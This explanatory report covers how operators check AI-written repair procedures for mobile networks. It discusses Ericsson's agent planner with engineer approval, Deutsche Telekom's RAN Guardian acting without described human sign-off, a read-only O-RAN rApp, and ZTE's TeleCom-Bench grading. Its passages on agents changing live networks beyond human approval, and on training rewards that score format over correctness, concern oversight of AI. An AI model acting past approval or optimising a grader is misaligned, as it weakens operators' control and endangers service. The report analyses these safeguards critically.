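# Checking AI-Written Repair Procedures for Mobile Networks Before They Are Used

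## How mobile network faults are repaired, and what changes when a model writes the plan

A mobile network connects phones by radio to the telephone system and the internet. Its outermost part, the radio access network (RAN), consists of the base stations and their antennas and radio software. Fibre and microwave links carry traffic from the RAN to the core network, where computers identify subscribers, set up calls and route data. The network operator, the company that runs the network, buys most of the equipment from a few vendors, including Ericsson, Nokia and ZTE.

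Some mobile network equipment is always out of order, and engineers repair it by following written steps. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can now draft those steps, as in Ericsson's plan-writing system and Deutsche Telekom's network agent. A wrong or missing step can cut off service to a region, including emergency calls. Somebody therefore has to confirm that a draft is sound before engineers act on it, but how much checking this requires and who should do it are still open questions.

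### One power fault, from alarm to repair

Suppose some radio units at a base station lose their input power. The base station sends an alarm, a short structured message, to the network operations centre, where the operator's staff watch the whole network day and night. Alcatel-Lucent (2011) documents a comparable alarm for transmission equipment. The record lists the severity (minor), the date and time, the probable cause (a lost battery feed, an open circuit breaker or a blown fuse), the effect on service (none yet) and the number of the procedure for clearing the alarm.

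Staff then open a trouble ticket. The sample ticket in *Large Language Models for Telecom* (2023) combines the alarm's identity, time and technical readings with the engineer's entries on the dispatch and the resolution. Operators keep these tickets for years, and a model can learn from them.

One underlying fault can set off many alarms at once, and engineers call the search for it root cause analysis. In fibre networks, according to *Large language models for optical network O&M* (2026), they compare the pattern of alarms with known correlations and with the role of each device, then identify the type of fault and the affected part of the network, ideally down to a single fibre span, board or module. In a RAN they also use performance counters, which are measurements that the equipment reports at fixed intervals (dropped calls, voltage, number of power failures), and configuration data,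 which records how each site is set up. Logs are another source, but there are far too many for anyone to read. Even on a test network, Hatami, Majlesara and colleagues (2025) counted more than 2,500 log lines from one base station in four minutes, as reported in *Automated Fault Detection in 5G Core Networks Using Large Language Models*.

For an input power failure, Shi, Jalli and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Multi-Agent System (MAS) and Fine-Tuned Small Language Models (SLMs)*, print a plan of five steps, drafted by a model:

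1. Look for related alarms of higher severity.
2. Find out whether the fault affects field-replaceable units, the parts that an engineer can swap on site.
3. Watch the power failure counter to see whether the trouble persists.
4. Read the voltage and current measurements.
5. If the matter is still unresolved, inspect the site or escalate.

In their case, the readings suggested a problem with individual radio units rather than a failure of the whole site. The likely cause was maintenance work or a brief interruption, but this diagnosis is not certain.

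If a breaker had tripped or a unit had needed a restart, an engineer would have needed permission to act. Work that can wait goes into a maintenance window, which the *Change Management Policy* of Louisiana's state Office of Technology Services defines as a period that technical staff designate in advance for maintenance that could disrupt service. Mobile operators usually choose the small hours. If a site is already down, engineers do not wait for the window. Afterwards, the engineer confirms that the alarm has cleared, the voltage stays normal over several readings, and phones can make calls through the site again. If the change has failed, the engineer usually applies the back-out plan, and logs an incident if the work overran its window and caused an outage, as set out in the University of Adelaide's *TS Implement Change Procedure*, a flowchart for university IT.

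### The method of procedure and the people behind it

Work on a live network follows a method of procedure (MOP), the approved, written sequence of steps for the job. A change manager on a ServiceNow forum, in *What Are Best Practices for MOP Backout Plans* (2016), divides it into preparation, implementation, validation and back-out. Back-out, or rollback, means returning the network to its state before the change. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), a notice from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, recommends a documented back-out plan for both scheduled and unscheduled work. It also recommends that operators consider testing new procedures and commands in a lab that simulates the target network and its load.

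Several parties contribute to a repair procedure, and each has different information. The vendor writes the equipment manuals and knows how the product behaves, including what faults other customers have had. It usually cannot see how the operator wired a particular site or what other work is happening that night. The operator's own engineers can see both, along with the live alarms, counters and configuration, but they know less about how the equipment works internally.

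Some operators split the job again, so that engineering staff plan the procedure and operations staff carry it out. ECG, a consultancy, describes this arrangement at companies such as Level(3). The split encourages careful planning, but the person entering the commands may not know the reason for their order. A contractor at the site sees the cabinet, the open breaker and perhaps the electrician who has just opened it, but almost nothing of the rest of the network. The FCC notice asks operators to ensure that contractors and suppliers' staff follow the current method of procedure, and that the document states how much oversight they need.

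Two other kinds of approver review the procedure. A subject expert, a senior engineer who knows this class of equipment, can judge whether the steps make technical sense, but only from the data supplied with them. A change board, the panel that approves planned work, typically gets a summary of the purpose, timing, risk and back-out plan. It is well placed to notice that two crews want to work on the same link on the same night, but it will rarely notice a wrong value in a command. All of these people can approve a procedure that contains an error none of them was in a position to see.

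### Steps that read and steps that change

A read-only step only collects information. A changing step alters the live network, for instance by locking a cell (taking it out of service), restarting a unit or editing a parameter. Repair plans mix the two. *TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a list of 23 tools for handling an alarm about an out-of-service cell. Some look up the configuration, check a licence or find out whether someone shut a board down by hand. Others reset a board, power it on or restart the entire base station. All the tools are in one numbered list that doesn't mark which ones are dangerous.

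A wrong read-only step mostly wastes time. The first four steps of the five-step power plan only collect information, so mistakes in them do little direct harm. But they can lead to a harmful change later. An engineer who reads the voltage of the wrong radio unit gets an accurate reading for that unit, and may then restart a healthy unit because of it.

Some steps are hard to classify. Lowering an alarm's urgency counts as a step that makes changes, even though it leaves the radio equipment as it was, because it alters what the operations centre sees and the next real fault may sit unnoticed in the queue.

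### How a model drafts the plan

A language model writes text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. This allows it to produce something that looks like a repair procedure for almost any alarm. Developers use two techniques, often together, to tie the text to actual equipment.

In retrieval, software searches a library of documents for passages relevant to the fault and adds them to the model's input. *5G Core Fault Detection and Root Cause Analysis using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a version for the core network. When a faulty message appears, such as a phone registration that the network rejected because of congestion, the software passes it and the preceding message to the model, which returns steps from the matching documents, with references. Fine-tuning is further training on examples from the field, and *Large Language Models for Telecom*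 proposed using old trouble tickets and product manuals. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so what the model has learned from these examples is only as current as its last round of training. With retrieval, an operator can add a new manual the day it appears, as long as someone also removes the old one.

*5G Core Fault Detection and Root Cause Analysis using Machine Learning* expects retrieval to yield answers free of hallucinations, which are fluent but unfounded statements. That seems too hopeful. *Advancing AI*, a Nokia white paper by Lee, Akyamac and colleagues that is otherwise enthusiastic about these tools, lists hallucination in mission-critical operations among the limitations the industry still has to address. Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, explain that hallucination can occur when a model relies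 on a superficial correlation between symptom and cause. For example, it may attribute slow downloads to congestion without checking the signalling between phone and network. The resulting sentence reads just as well as one based on evidence. Some of the general-purpose models that Xiao and colleagues tried also produced commands that do not exist, even though they had been given the full tool list.

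A plan can also be grounded, meaning that the documents or data given to the model support it, and still be wrong for the situation. Lee and colleagues include a sample answer from Nokia's digital assistant, which was asked which alarm is the most common and how to fix it. The answer names the alarm and explains how to change its urgency level and reporting delays, with page references to the manual. An engineer who followed it would have changed the alarm's settings without repairing any underlying fault.

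What changes most, I think it is fair to say of any such system, is the number of texts that need checking.

A vendor writes and tests a procedure for a power alarm once, and engineers then use the same text for years, so they have many chances to find a mistake in it. A model writes a new plan for every fault. Lee and colleagues also note that a model's behaviour is not guaranteed to be deterministic. The same alarm on two nights can therefore produce two different plans, and approval of the first does not cover the second.

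### Five ways for a procedure to be wrong

**Missing step.** A plan for the power fault leaves out the check for whether anyone is already working at the site. The operator sends a second crew to a breaker that the first crew opened on purpose, and the repair takes hours longer. Omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to think of what is not on the page. They can also have worse consequences than a delay, as in the Optus outage of 2025, when three reviewers failed to notice that a step was missing.

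Nokia's manuals contain procedures for nearly the same power alarm on different products. In *Procedure 5-59*, the engineer checks at step 5 whether the voltage is normal at both connectors, and if it is, the procedure ends. In *Procedure 5-2*, if the voltage is normal at step 5, the engineer goes on to step 6, which is to pull the controller card out of the shelf and reset a tripped breaker. The surviving wording of the two is so similar that a search for the alarm's name could easily return the procedure for the wrong equipment. An engineer given Procedure 5-2 instead of 5-59 would then remove a working controller while following a genuine Nokia manual.

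A plan can put reasonable steps in the wrong order. According to both procedures, the alarm means that one of two redundant power feeds has been lost. If a plan has the engineer open the breaker on the second feed for a test before the first feed is working again, the equipment loses all power. If that equipment serves a base station, the calls there drop and emergency callers depend on whatever coverage the neighbouring cells provide.

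**No rollback.** The change manager on the ServiceNow forum complains of back-out plans that contain only "restore from backup" or "rollback changes", which is too little detail for a colleague to follow if the person doing the work becomes unavailable. If a new parameter value stops phones from connecting and nobody wrote down the old value, a fault that could have been fixed in ten minutes can last all night.

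A model may follow an **outdated instruction** if a software upgrade changes what a command does but the old manual stays in the library the model draws from. An incorrect manual led to a large outage in Japan in July 2022, when the operator KDDI used it for maintenance on core routers and caused a serious routing error, Mobile World Live reports. BTW Media puts the number of affected voice users at about 23 million. It also cites a parliamentary record showing that calls from KDDI's network to 119, the fire and ambulance number, were about 63 percent below normal during the incident, and calls to the police about 45 percent below. Other networks carried more emergency calls during the outage, so these figures don't show how many people failed to get help. But the minister responsible said the outage had hindered emergency calls (Euronews, 2022).

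### Checking while the fault lasts

A fault persists while the repair plan is being checked, and how much that matters depends on the state of the network. If a base station has lost one of its two power feeds, it still works on the other, and an hour of review doesn't affect customers. If the second feed also fails, the site runs on batteries, if it has them, and once those are empty each further minute of review prolongs the outage. The pressure to skip the check is greatest then, as is the temptation to try drastic steps such as a full restart.

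A fast draft adds to this pressure. Ten minutes of review add little to a plan that takes an engineer an hour to write, but they are nearly the whole delay when a model writes the plan in a few seconds, so anyone who wants shorter repairs will look to cut review first. The time saved by cutting review can easily be lost again during the repair. KDDI's *The July 2 Communication Failure and Our Response* (2022) attributes the start of the outage to the misconfigured route, but its length to the procedure for recovery work in a congested network.

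## Ericsson's plan-writing system and Deutsche Telekom's network agent

Ericsson and Deutsche Telekom have made different choices about when a person must be involved in repairs. In a system that Ericsson researchers described in November 2025, software drafts the repair plan and an engineer must approve it before anything runs. In the same month, Deutsche Telekom announced that an agent was live in its German mobile network. An agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action and calls other software to perform it. The company says its agent carries out some corrective actions itself.

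### From alarm to report in Ericsson's system

Shi and colleagues built this system from six agents, and it produced the five-step plan for an input power failure. The system starts when a monitoring program detects an alarm or a performance figure beyond its agreed limit. The program turns the event into a request in plain English. In this case, the request was to find the input power failures of the last 15 minutes and the worst-affected equipment. An orchestrator agent receives the request and distributes the work.

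The solution planner drafts the steps using Ericsson's troubleshooting documents. The researchers had indexed these as a knowledge graph, which links related terms and passages so that a search for an alarm also finds the counters connected with it. At this stage, the draft would suit any site with the same alarm.

Next, the executor specifies the equipment, period and measurements. The engineer reviews the detailed plan and approves it or gives feedback. After approval, the executor runs the plan, and the data retriever queries the databases in parallel for counters, alarms and logs. The root cause analyser compares the results with documents about known causes and with input from subject experts. Finally, the dashboard agent builds a web page with the findings, the actions taken and the recommended next steps, which an expert then validates.

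It makes sense to ask for approval after the executor stage, because a correct generic plan becomes wrong if it names the wrong radio unit. An engineer who approved the plan one stage earlier would not have seen that name.

The scope of the approval is less clear. Shi and colleagues do not say which of their steps are read-only and which make changes, so the right-hand column is based on what each step involves.

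| Step | What it involves | Read-only or changing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Related alarms | Identify alarms of higher severity and resolve them | Identifying: read-only. Resolving: changing |
| 2. Affected units | Count them; one unit suggests a local supply problem, several a fault in the power distribution | Read-only |
| 3. Power failure counter | A steady rise suggests a lasting fault; a rise only in busy hours suggests an undersized supply or unsuitable cabling | Read-only |
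| 4. Voltage and current | Read 13 counters, including the highest and lowest values | Read-only |
| 5. Site visit or escalation | Inspect the site or pass the problem on if it remains | Inspecting: read-only. Any repair on site: changing |

Step 1 looks harmless in a short summary, but its full wording means the engineer must resolve the more serious alarms as well as find them. That could mean replacing a fuse or restarting a whole base station, and the plan doesn't specify which. Someone who skims five lines that are mostly about collecting data could approve an open-ended repair without noticing.

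The plan may also be missing a step. The system named maintenance work as one likely cause of the power failure, but none of the five steps looks up planned work at the site. A single query might have shown whether maintenance was the cause. Shi and colleagues call the plan a partial example, so the full version may include such a step.

Their other trial concerned the core network, where phones were having trouble maintaining data sessions. The engineer approved a plan to examine counters, signalling, logs and the state of one network function. The system then reported that the NRF, the directory that the core's functions use to find each other, was suspended, and recommended restoring it immediately. That is a step that changes the network, and it is not among the steps that Shi and colleagues print for this plan.

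So in both trials the engineer gave approval before the diagnosis, mostly for collecting data. The riskiest decision, what to do about the cause, came up only in the final report. An expert validates that report, but Shi and colleagues describe no second approval for commands that follow from it. They also don't report how often engineers rejected or corrected a plan, or how long they spent reviewing it. Without those figures, it is hard to know whether the approval works as a check or engineers simply click through.

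### What the training rewards measure

Large commercial models are expensive to run, and operators hesitate to send network data to an outside company. Ericsson's researchers therefore trained a small model as the solution planner. It has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

They trained the model in two stages, first on questions paired with good answers and then with reinforcement fine-tuning. In the second stage, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a scoring program gives each one a number, called the reward. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If three plans receive 4, 6 and 8, the model moves towards the plan with 8, even if all three leave out the same safety check. This kind of training doesn't correct an omission that every plan shares, because the omission doesn't lower any plan's reward relative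 to the others.

Four things earned rewards in Ericsson's case:

- **Format:** the answer has labels around it and around each step, so that other software can split it up.
- **Completeness:** the answer includes all the relevant counters, alarms and configuration commands.
- **Relevance:** the actions and the reasoning keep to the fault in question.
- **Groundedness:** every counter, alarm and component in the answer also appears in the retrieved documents.

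The average total reward rose from 5.96 to 10.51, and its standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average, fell from 2.17 to 0.38. Format accounts for 2.79 points of the rise and the other three rewards together for 1.75, so about three fifths of the measured improvement came from putting labels in the right places. The executor needs these labels to split a plan into steps and run it, but their placement has no bearing on whether the steps are right.

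The lower standard deviation shows that the scores vary less. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign of more consistent output, but two plans with quite different steps can get the same score. A model could also be consistent by leaving out the same vital check every time. For an operator, that could be worse than random mistakes, because the check would be missed at every site with that alarm.

A plan based on Nokia's power Procedure 5-2 for equipment that needs Procedure 5-59 would still score full marks for groundedness, since every part it names is in the retrieved manual. Completeness is closer to what a reviewer wants, but a grader can only look for what the documents mention, and they don't record that a crew is at the site tonight or that the batteries are nearly empty. None of the rewards covers the order of the steps, the rollback or the damage a step could do, so a plan that restarts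 the base station before reading the voltage could still score well.

The grader for the three content rewards was a small language model, Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off to save time. The planner being trained was a version of the same model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had retrained, so the two probably share some gaps in their knowledge of radio equipment. Training also pushes the planner towards whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not an engineer would agree with the score.

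Shi and colleagues compare the trained planner's output with that of other models for the input power failure alarm. They find its plan about as good as one from GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and far more specific than the untrained version's plan. This is encouraging for the training method, but the comparison covers only one alarm, and GPT-4o mini was no longer new at the time.

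### Fifty plans that experts checked

Subject experts did help prepare the training data. *Think Less, Label Better* (Shi, Macdonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same team produced it. They wrote 50 questions by hand from documents about telecom power systems. Three large language models drafted step-by-step answers, and experts then verified and refined them for accuracy and completeness.

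A model used these 50 pairs as examples to write more. For each new pair, it was given three of the 50, chosen at random, and passages from the documents. A second model, Qwen3-8B, then rewrote the answer to make it clearer and base it more closely on the documents. This produced 813 pairs on power failures. An automatic filter kept 273 of them, which no expert checked.

A question-answer pair passed the filter only if it was fully grounded in the retrieved passages, the passages contained enough information to answer the question, and every technical term in the pair appeared in the passages. These tests are good at removing invented counters but poor at finding a missing step or a sentence that names the right counter and misinterprets it.

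Qwen3-8B also did the filtering, so the same model helped find the passages, rewrote the answers and selected which ones to keep. When Qwen3-8B wrote the pairs alone, 77 percent passed its filter, compared with 3 percent of those from a larger model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Qwen3-8B's answers may well have been better, but a model may also be more likely to pass text like its own, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

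As another test of quality, the team mixed one machine-made pair with three expert-checked ones and asked a larger model to pick out the machine-made one. It failed 75 percent of the time, the same rate as random guessing. So the machine-made pairs closely resemble the expert-checked ones, at least to another model. But a plan with a wrong voltage limit also closely resembles a correct plan, which is why a busy reviewer might let it pass.

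Producing and filtering the whole set took about 65 minutes, whereas experts would have needed weeks. As a compromise, experts could have checked a random sample of the 273 pairs. Even 40 or 50 would have given a rough error rate, which the team doesn't report.

### Six times faster than which engineers?

Shi and colleagues' most prominent claim for the system is that, compared with human engineers, it cut the mean troubleshooting time per node (one piece of network equipment) to a sixth and improved accuracy by 10 percent. In their conclusion, they describe the time saving as "up to" sixfold, which would make that figure the best case rather than the average.

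They do not give the number of faults behind these figures. They also don't say how many engineers were in the comparison, how experienced they were, or whether they had the same documents and database access. Nor do they explain who judged accuracy or what counted as accurate, which might be the right root cause, the right plan, or agreement with an expert's opinion. The 10 percent improvement is also ambiguous, since starting from 70 correct diagnoses in a hundred, it could mean 77 or 80.

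The time saving is believable, because software that queries several databases at once will be faster than a person who opens them one after another. But the measured time may not include the engineer's approval. If it doesn't, and the review takes as long as the system's own work, the sixfold saving would fall to threefold.

The team used GPT-4o mini as the language model in the troubleshooting trials, but the reward figures are for the small planner they trained themselves. Apparently, nobody has measured the trained planner's effect on repair time or accuracy. The trials show that the chain of agents can work from start to finish on two kinds of fault, but not that an operator could review the plans less thoroughly than it reviews an engineer's.

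### Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian

Deutsche Telekom started with the narrower problem of crowds. When tens of thousands of people come to a parade or a Christmas market, the nearest cells can run out of capacity. In its RAN Guardian Agent system, one agent searches online directories and social media for public events in Germany and estimates their size and location. Another compares the expected traffic with the capacity of nearby antennas, monitors the network in real time and recommends measures. A third carries out the measures, for instance by reallocating network resources or adjusting the configuration, and records its actions and their outcomes. Deutsche Telekom wrote in November 2025 that work which used to take about an hour now takes a few minutes.

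The company said little about how the agent is controlled. It gave two examples of what the agent can change, but no list of permitted actions, no maximum size for a change and no sites that are off limits. It did not mention anyone approving a recommendation before the change is made. The only checks it described are automatic. Software verifies the list of events, and the agents can validate each other's results. The German version, Deutsche Telekom's *KI-Agenten für das Mobilfunknetz der Telekom* (2025), describes the agents as monitoring and correcting each other. The announcement does not mention rollback, although the record of actions would help an engineer work out what to undo.

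The underlying model also changed before the agent went live. When Deutsche Telekom introduced the project in February 2025, it said the agent had been tested and verified and was built with Google's Gemini 2.0. The live version uses Gemini 2.5. A newer model is usually more capable, but it can respond differently to the same data, so the earlier test results may not apply. The November announcement mentions no new tests.

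Ahmed Hafez, who is responsible for Deutsche Telekom's network strategy, gave more detail at an industry forum. He was talking about the company's agents in general, so his remarks may not all apply to RAN Guardian. According to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025), he said that letting an agent choose only from a finite list of safe actions can reduce risk. A human team verifies and reviews what the agents do, but the company is happy to let the agents decide on most actions. Staff can stop the AI at any point, and the agent logs what happened.

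The finite list is probably the most valuable of these measures, because experts can study each permitted action once, without time pressure, instead of studying every plan urgently. But few actions are always safe. Reducing the power of one cell is harmless while its neighbour covers the same streets, but leaves people without service if the neighbour is down. A useful list would have to include the conditions under which each action is allowed.

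Switching off an agent doesn't undo its changes. A bad setting stays in the network until somebody restores the old one.

Some results were available before the Mobile World Congress in March 2026. Geelen (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, a company release, that RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. In the carnival season, it identified about 130 events with over 10,000 expected participants each. Before these events, it checked the 611 mobile sites that served them, and it monitored most of the sites live. Five sites reached peak load, and the agent adjusted them during the events.

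The agent changed settings at fewer than one in a hundred of the sites it had checked, which suggests restraint. Judging whether the changes helped would require knowing how many of the hundred-odd actions relieved the congestion, how many were reversed by staff, and what happened at similar sites without the agent. Geelen doesn't give these figures or describe any failed action.

Deutsche Telekom is extending the agent's use, first to the Czech Republic and Croatia. It has also developed a successor, MINDR, which covers the transport links and the core network as well as the RAN, and plans the first production releases for later in 2026. According to a Deutsche Telekom fact sheet (2026), several agents in MINDR assess each suspected root cause together to reduce false alarms. This should catch some mistakes, but it is not independent review if the agents run on the same family of models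 and read the same data, because an error in the data would mislead all of them.

Deutsche Telekom already automates much more than its response to crowds. *Deutsche Telekom’s OpenAI partnership has scaled from pilot to full production* (RCR Wireless News, 2026) reports that the company resolves roughly 70 percent of network incidents automatically. In October 2026, the company said it wants increasingly autonomous networks but will retain human approval for critical changes, according to *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026).

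The outcome then depends on which changes count as critical, and the type of command is not enough to determine this. Moving capacity between two cells in central Cologne is routine, but the same command could cut off emergency calls in a valley with a single mast.

### A model that cannot touch the network

Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026), working in Singapore and at the University of Sussex, have tried a third arrangement, in which the model has no way to change anything. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation* describes their system, built for O-RAN, an architecture whose open interfaces let operators combine equipment from different vendors and add their own programs. An rApp is one of these programs, for tasks that don't need an answer within a fraction of a second.

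Their rApp collects network events in batches and passes them to GPT-4.1-mini, another small OpenAI model. The model first classifies the behaviour as normal or abnormal. If it needs more evidence, it can request logs or configuration data through tools that accept only narrow queries. It then explains the fault to the operator's engineer and proposes a change, which separate software applies only if the engineer approves. That software also ends the investigation after a fixed number of rounds, for example five, even if the model requests more.

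The strength of this design is that its limits hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Whatever the model writes, the radio equipment receives no command until a person has agreed.

Ngo and colleagues tested the rApp on two indoor cells at their university in Singapore. They deliberately misconfigured the rule for handover, the transfer of a phone from one cell to the next, and sent a robot dog with a 5G camera back and forth across the boundary. The camera's connection jumped repeatedly between the cells, and the video stuttered.

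Under this rule, a phone reports a neighbouring cell once its signal has been stronger than the current cell's by a set margin for a set time. The margin has two parts, an offset and a hysteresis, an extra allowance against rapid switching. The model recommended raising both parts from 2 to 4 decibels and the waiting time from 100 to 320 milliseconds. The engineer approved, and the video ran more steadily with the new settings.

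The simplified dialogue that Ngo and colleagues print works as a demonstration, but it also shows how little an approval can involve. The model's diagnosis is that handovers are happening at signal differences of less than 1 decibel. With an offset of 2 decibels, differences that small should not normally have triggered the rule. Perhaps another setting was involved, or the shortened dialogue leaves something out. An expert reviewer should have asked about this, but the engineer asks only for the model's recommended values and then approves them.

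The settings that reached the cells are also puzzling. The researchers list them as offset 6, hysteresis 4 and time-to-trigger 3, but the recommendation was 4 decibels, 4 decibels and 320 milliseconds. These may be codes for the same values, or come from another run, but the paper contains no conversion. On a live network, an engineer would need to see the exact values the software is about to write, in unambiguous units.

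After the change, the rApp closes the case with a message that the connection is expected to stabilise, without waiting to see whether it does. The researchers measured the video afterwards, in one run with the rApp and one without, but they describe no automatic check and no rollback. Such a check would be important here because if the margin is too wide, a phone stays on a fading cell for too long and the call drops. Measuring the frame rate on one robot's camera would not reveal how often that happens to other users.

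Finally, the test used a single fault that the researchers had planted. The model's ability to identify the right cause on a network with several real faults at once remains untested, as does the engineer's ability to notice when the model is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is evidence against it, makes a single approval a weaker safeguard than it appears on a diagram.

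### Where the three systems stand on the TM Forum scale

The industry rates how much a network does by itself on a common scale from the TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. The levels are manual operation (0), assisted (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full autonomy (5). NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* puts most network operations today at Level 2 to 3, where software speeds up ready-made solutions in selected parts of the network. To reach Level 4 to 5, agents would have to understand what the operator wants, sense the network in real time, develop plans, weigh trade-offs and coordinate actions across the whole network. NVIDIA sells the technology for this, so it has an interest in describing the higher levels as the goal.

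The levels given here for the three systems are inferred from their descriptions. The Net Analyzer fits around Level 2, since it diagnoses one kind of fault and a person decides on every change. Ericsson's system drafts its own plans, which NVIDIA associates with the higher levels, but it can't run them without approval, so Level 2 to 3 seems about right. RAN Guardian detects problems and acts on them without waiting for a person, but only in the RAN and for a limited range of problems. That suggests Level 3, or arguably Level 4 for crowd management alone. MINDR, which covers the whole network, is meant to reach Level 4.

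A system at a higher level is not necessarily more dangerous. An agent that makes small, reversible capacity adjustments on its own may do less harm than a Level 2 system whose plans include restarts that a tired engineer approves. The scale measures how much work software has taken over from people. To decide how much checking a system needs, an operator has to look at the actions it can take and their consequences. NVIDIA recommends explicit approval thresholds in higher-risk areas, so that operators can review proposals before any change to the live network.

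Guy Lupo, who leads the TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, makes a similar distinction in TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*: "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." In his view, an operator should be able to show which agent acted, what it changed, why, and whether it had permission. Logs aren't enough if nobody can reconstruct the decision from them. In October 2026 the TM Forum announced a certification that requires operators to produce this kind of evidence. Few seem ready for it. In a survey by the TM Forum and IBM, 72 percent of communications providers considered their AI trustworthy, but 14 percent could produce evidence that it was.

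## ZTE's benchmark and the use of models as graders

An operator can test a model's repair plans by giving it faults that engineers have already repaired and comparing its answers with theirs. ZTE released such a test, TeleCom-Bench, in May 2026. Its main finding is that language models identify the cause of a fault fairly well but rarely manage to write the repair plan. The published scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, mainly because of how ZTE marked the plans. If the finding holds, operators could let models diagnose faults and leave the plans to engineers.

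### What TeleCom-Bench asks of a model

TeleCom-Bench contains 22,678 questions. About three quarters of them test knowledge of radio theory, standards and products. The other 5,236 come from the workflows of software agents on live networks and cover six tasks:

1. Intent recognition: decide what kind of job an engineer's request describes.
2. Entity extraction: pick out the places, cells and times in the request.
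3. Event verification: use network data to confirm that the reported problem exists, for example that load is uneven between 4G cells.
4. Tool invocation: choose software tools, put them in order and fill in their settings.
5. Root cause diagnosis: work out the cause from alarms and measurements.
6. Solution generation: write the repair steps, using tools from a given list.

The reference answers come from work on live networks, and senior engineers audited them. This gives the benchmark an advantage over tests built from public standards, which don't cover how one vendor's board behaves after a reset.

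Xiao and colleagues tested eight models. The models did well on the first two tasks, and six of them scored 99.72 percent on entity extraction. They did much worse on the last two tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the solution scores also split by question language.

| Model | Root cause | Solutions | Solutions, English | Solutions, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 71.49 | 4.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
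| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.00 | 5.61 | 9.42 | 1.79 |
| Doubao-pro | 61.33 | 30.72 | 26.91 | 34.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.92 | 15.02 | 13.90 | 16.14 |
| Kimi K2 | 57.85 | 8.45 | 4.04 | 12.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49.28 | 22.42 | 0.45 | 44.39 |
| Grok 4.1 | 48.60 | 14.58 | 9.87 | 19.28 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26.63 | 9.64 | 16.59 | 2.69 |

Every model did worse on repairs than on diagnosis. Xiao and colleagues call this drop the "Execution Wall" and describe it as universal, but they define it as a gap of more than 50 percentage points, and only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 have one that large.

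### Marking plans by exact match

Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that the models can link symptoms to causes but can't turn a cause into a safe sequence of commands. Another possibility is that many of the plans were reasonable but were marked wrong. The researchers class solution generation as a task with a structured answer, and for those tasks they count only exact matches with the reference.

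Each plan must have counted as entirely right or entirely wrong, because every figure in the last two columns of the table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 223 (60 and 77 for Doubao-pro). TeleCom-Bench lists 983 solution questions, so the published scores may cover fewer than half of them.

The alarm with the 23 tools shows how exact matching affects a plan. The question already gives the cause, fragmented resources for carrying radio signal data, and recommends the command that clears the fragments. The reference plan runs this command, checks whether the alarm has cleared, and notifies a person. One model's plan first watches the alarm for three minutes in case it clears on its own. If it doesn't, the plan runs the same command and checks the alarm again.

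Many engineers would approve of the wait, since it can avoid a needless change. The missing last step for when the command fails is a real gap, though. Exact matching doesn't distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones, so a plan that restarted the whole base station for no reason would also score zero.

Gemini 2.5 matched 99 of the Chinese reference plans but only one of the English ones. It is more likely that its English answers had a different layout from the reference, or that the two sets of questions differ in some other way, than that the model knows how to repair base stations only in Chinese.

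Qwen3-235B's solution score is even stranger. It is listed as 4.67 overall but zero in both languages, although the overall score is the plain average of the two languages for six of the other seven models. Whichever figure is right, the model got nothing on hundreds of questions after naming most of the causes correctly, so it probably gave its answers in the wrong format. It also leads the diagnosis column only because it scored 99.52 percent on one of the two question sets. On the other, which covers alarms from a single part of the network, it scored 43.46 percent, and five other models did no better.

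The tool invocation scores are also evidence that models can write executable sequences. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.06 percent on that task and Gemini 2.5 scored 90.80 percent, although both did badly on repairs. Repairs may well be harder than the workflows in the tool task, but the difference in how the two tasks were graded could explain much of the gap.

A wrong format matters if software has to run the plan, but it usually prevents the plan from running, whereas a wrong step in a readable plan gets carried out. To find out how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, ZTE could have asked engineers to sort a hundred of them into sound, flawed but harmless, and harmful. TeleCom-Bench shows that general-purpose models seldom reproduce the plan in the reference answer, but not that 70 to 95 percent of their plans would fail on a real network.

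### The 95 percent threshold and newer models

Xiao and colleagues write that even the best score is far below the 95 percent required for autonomous use in live networks, but they give no calculation or source for this threshold.

A single percentage also seems inadequate as a threshold for autonomous use. If an operator has 200 faults a night and 95 percent of the plans are right, ten are wrong. Ten plans that read the wrong voltage counter would do less harm than one that restarts the only base station in a valley. The threshold would therefore have to be much stricter for restarts than for reading counters. A few hundred test questions are too few to support a claim about rare, serious errors.

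All eight models date from 2025, and none comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody seems to have published TeleCom-Bench scores for newer models, which may do considerably better, particularly at following a required format. ZTE has released the questions and the scoring code, so an operator could run the test on whatever model it plans to use. Because the test is public, however, its answers can end up in the training data of later models.

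### TeleLogs, a test of diagnosis alone

An earlier test, TeleLogs, avoids the difficulty of marking plans by using multiple-choice questions. *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a set of simulated drive tests based on real network settings. In each one, a phone in a moving vehicle measures the network, and its download speed falls below 600 megabits per second. The model receives the measurements and antenna settings and chooses among eight causes. For example, the vehicle may be going faster than 40 km/h, the antenna may point too far down, or the phone may be changing cells too often.

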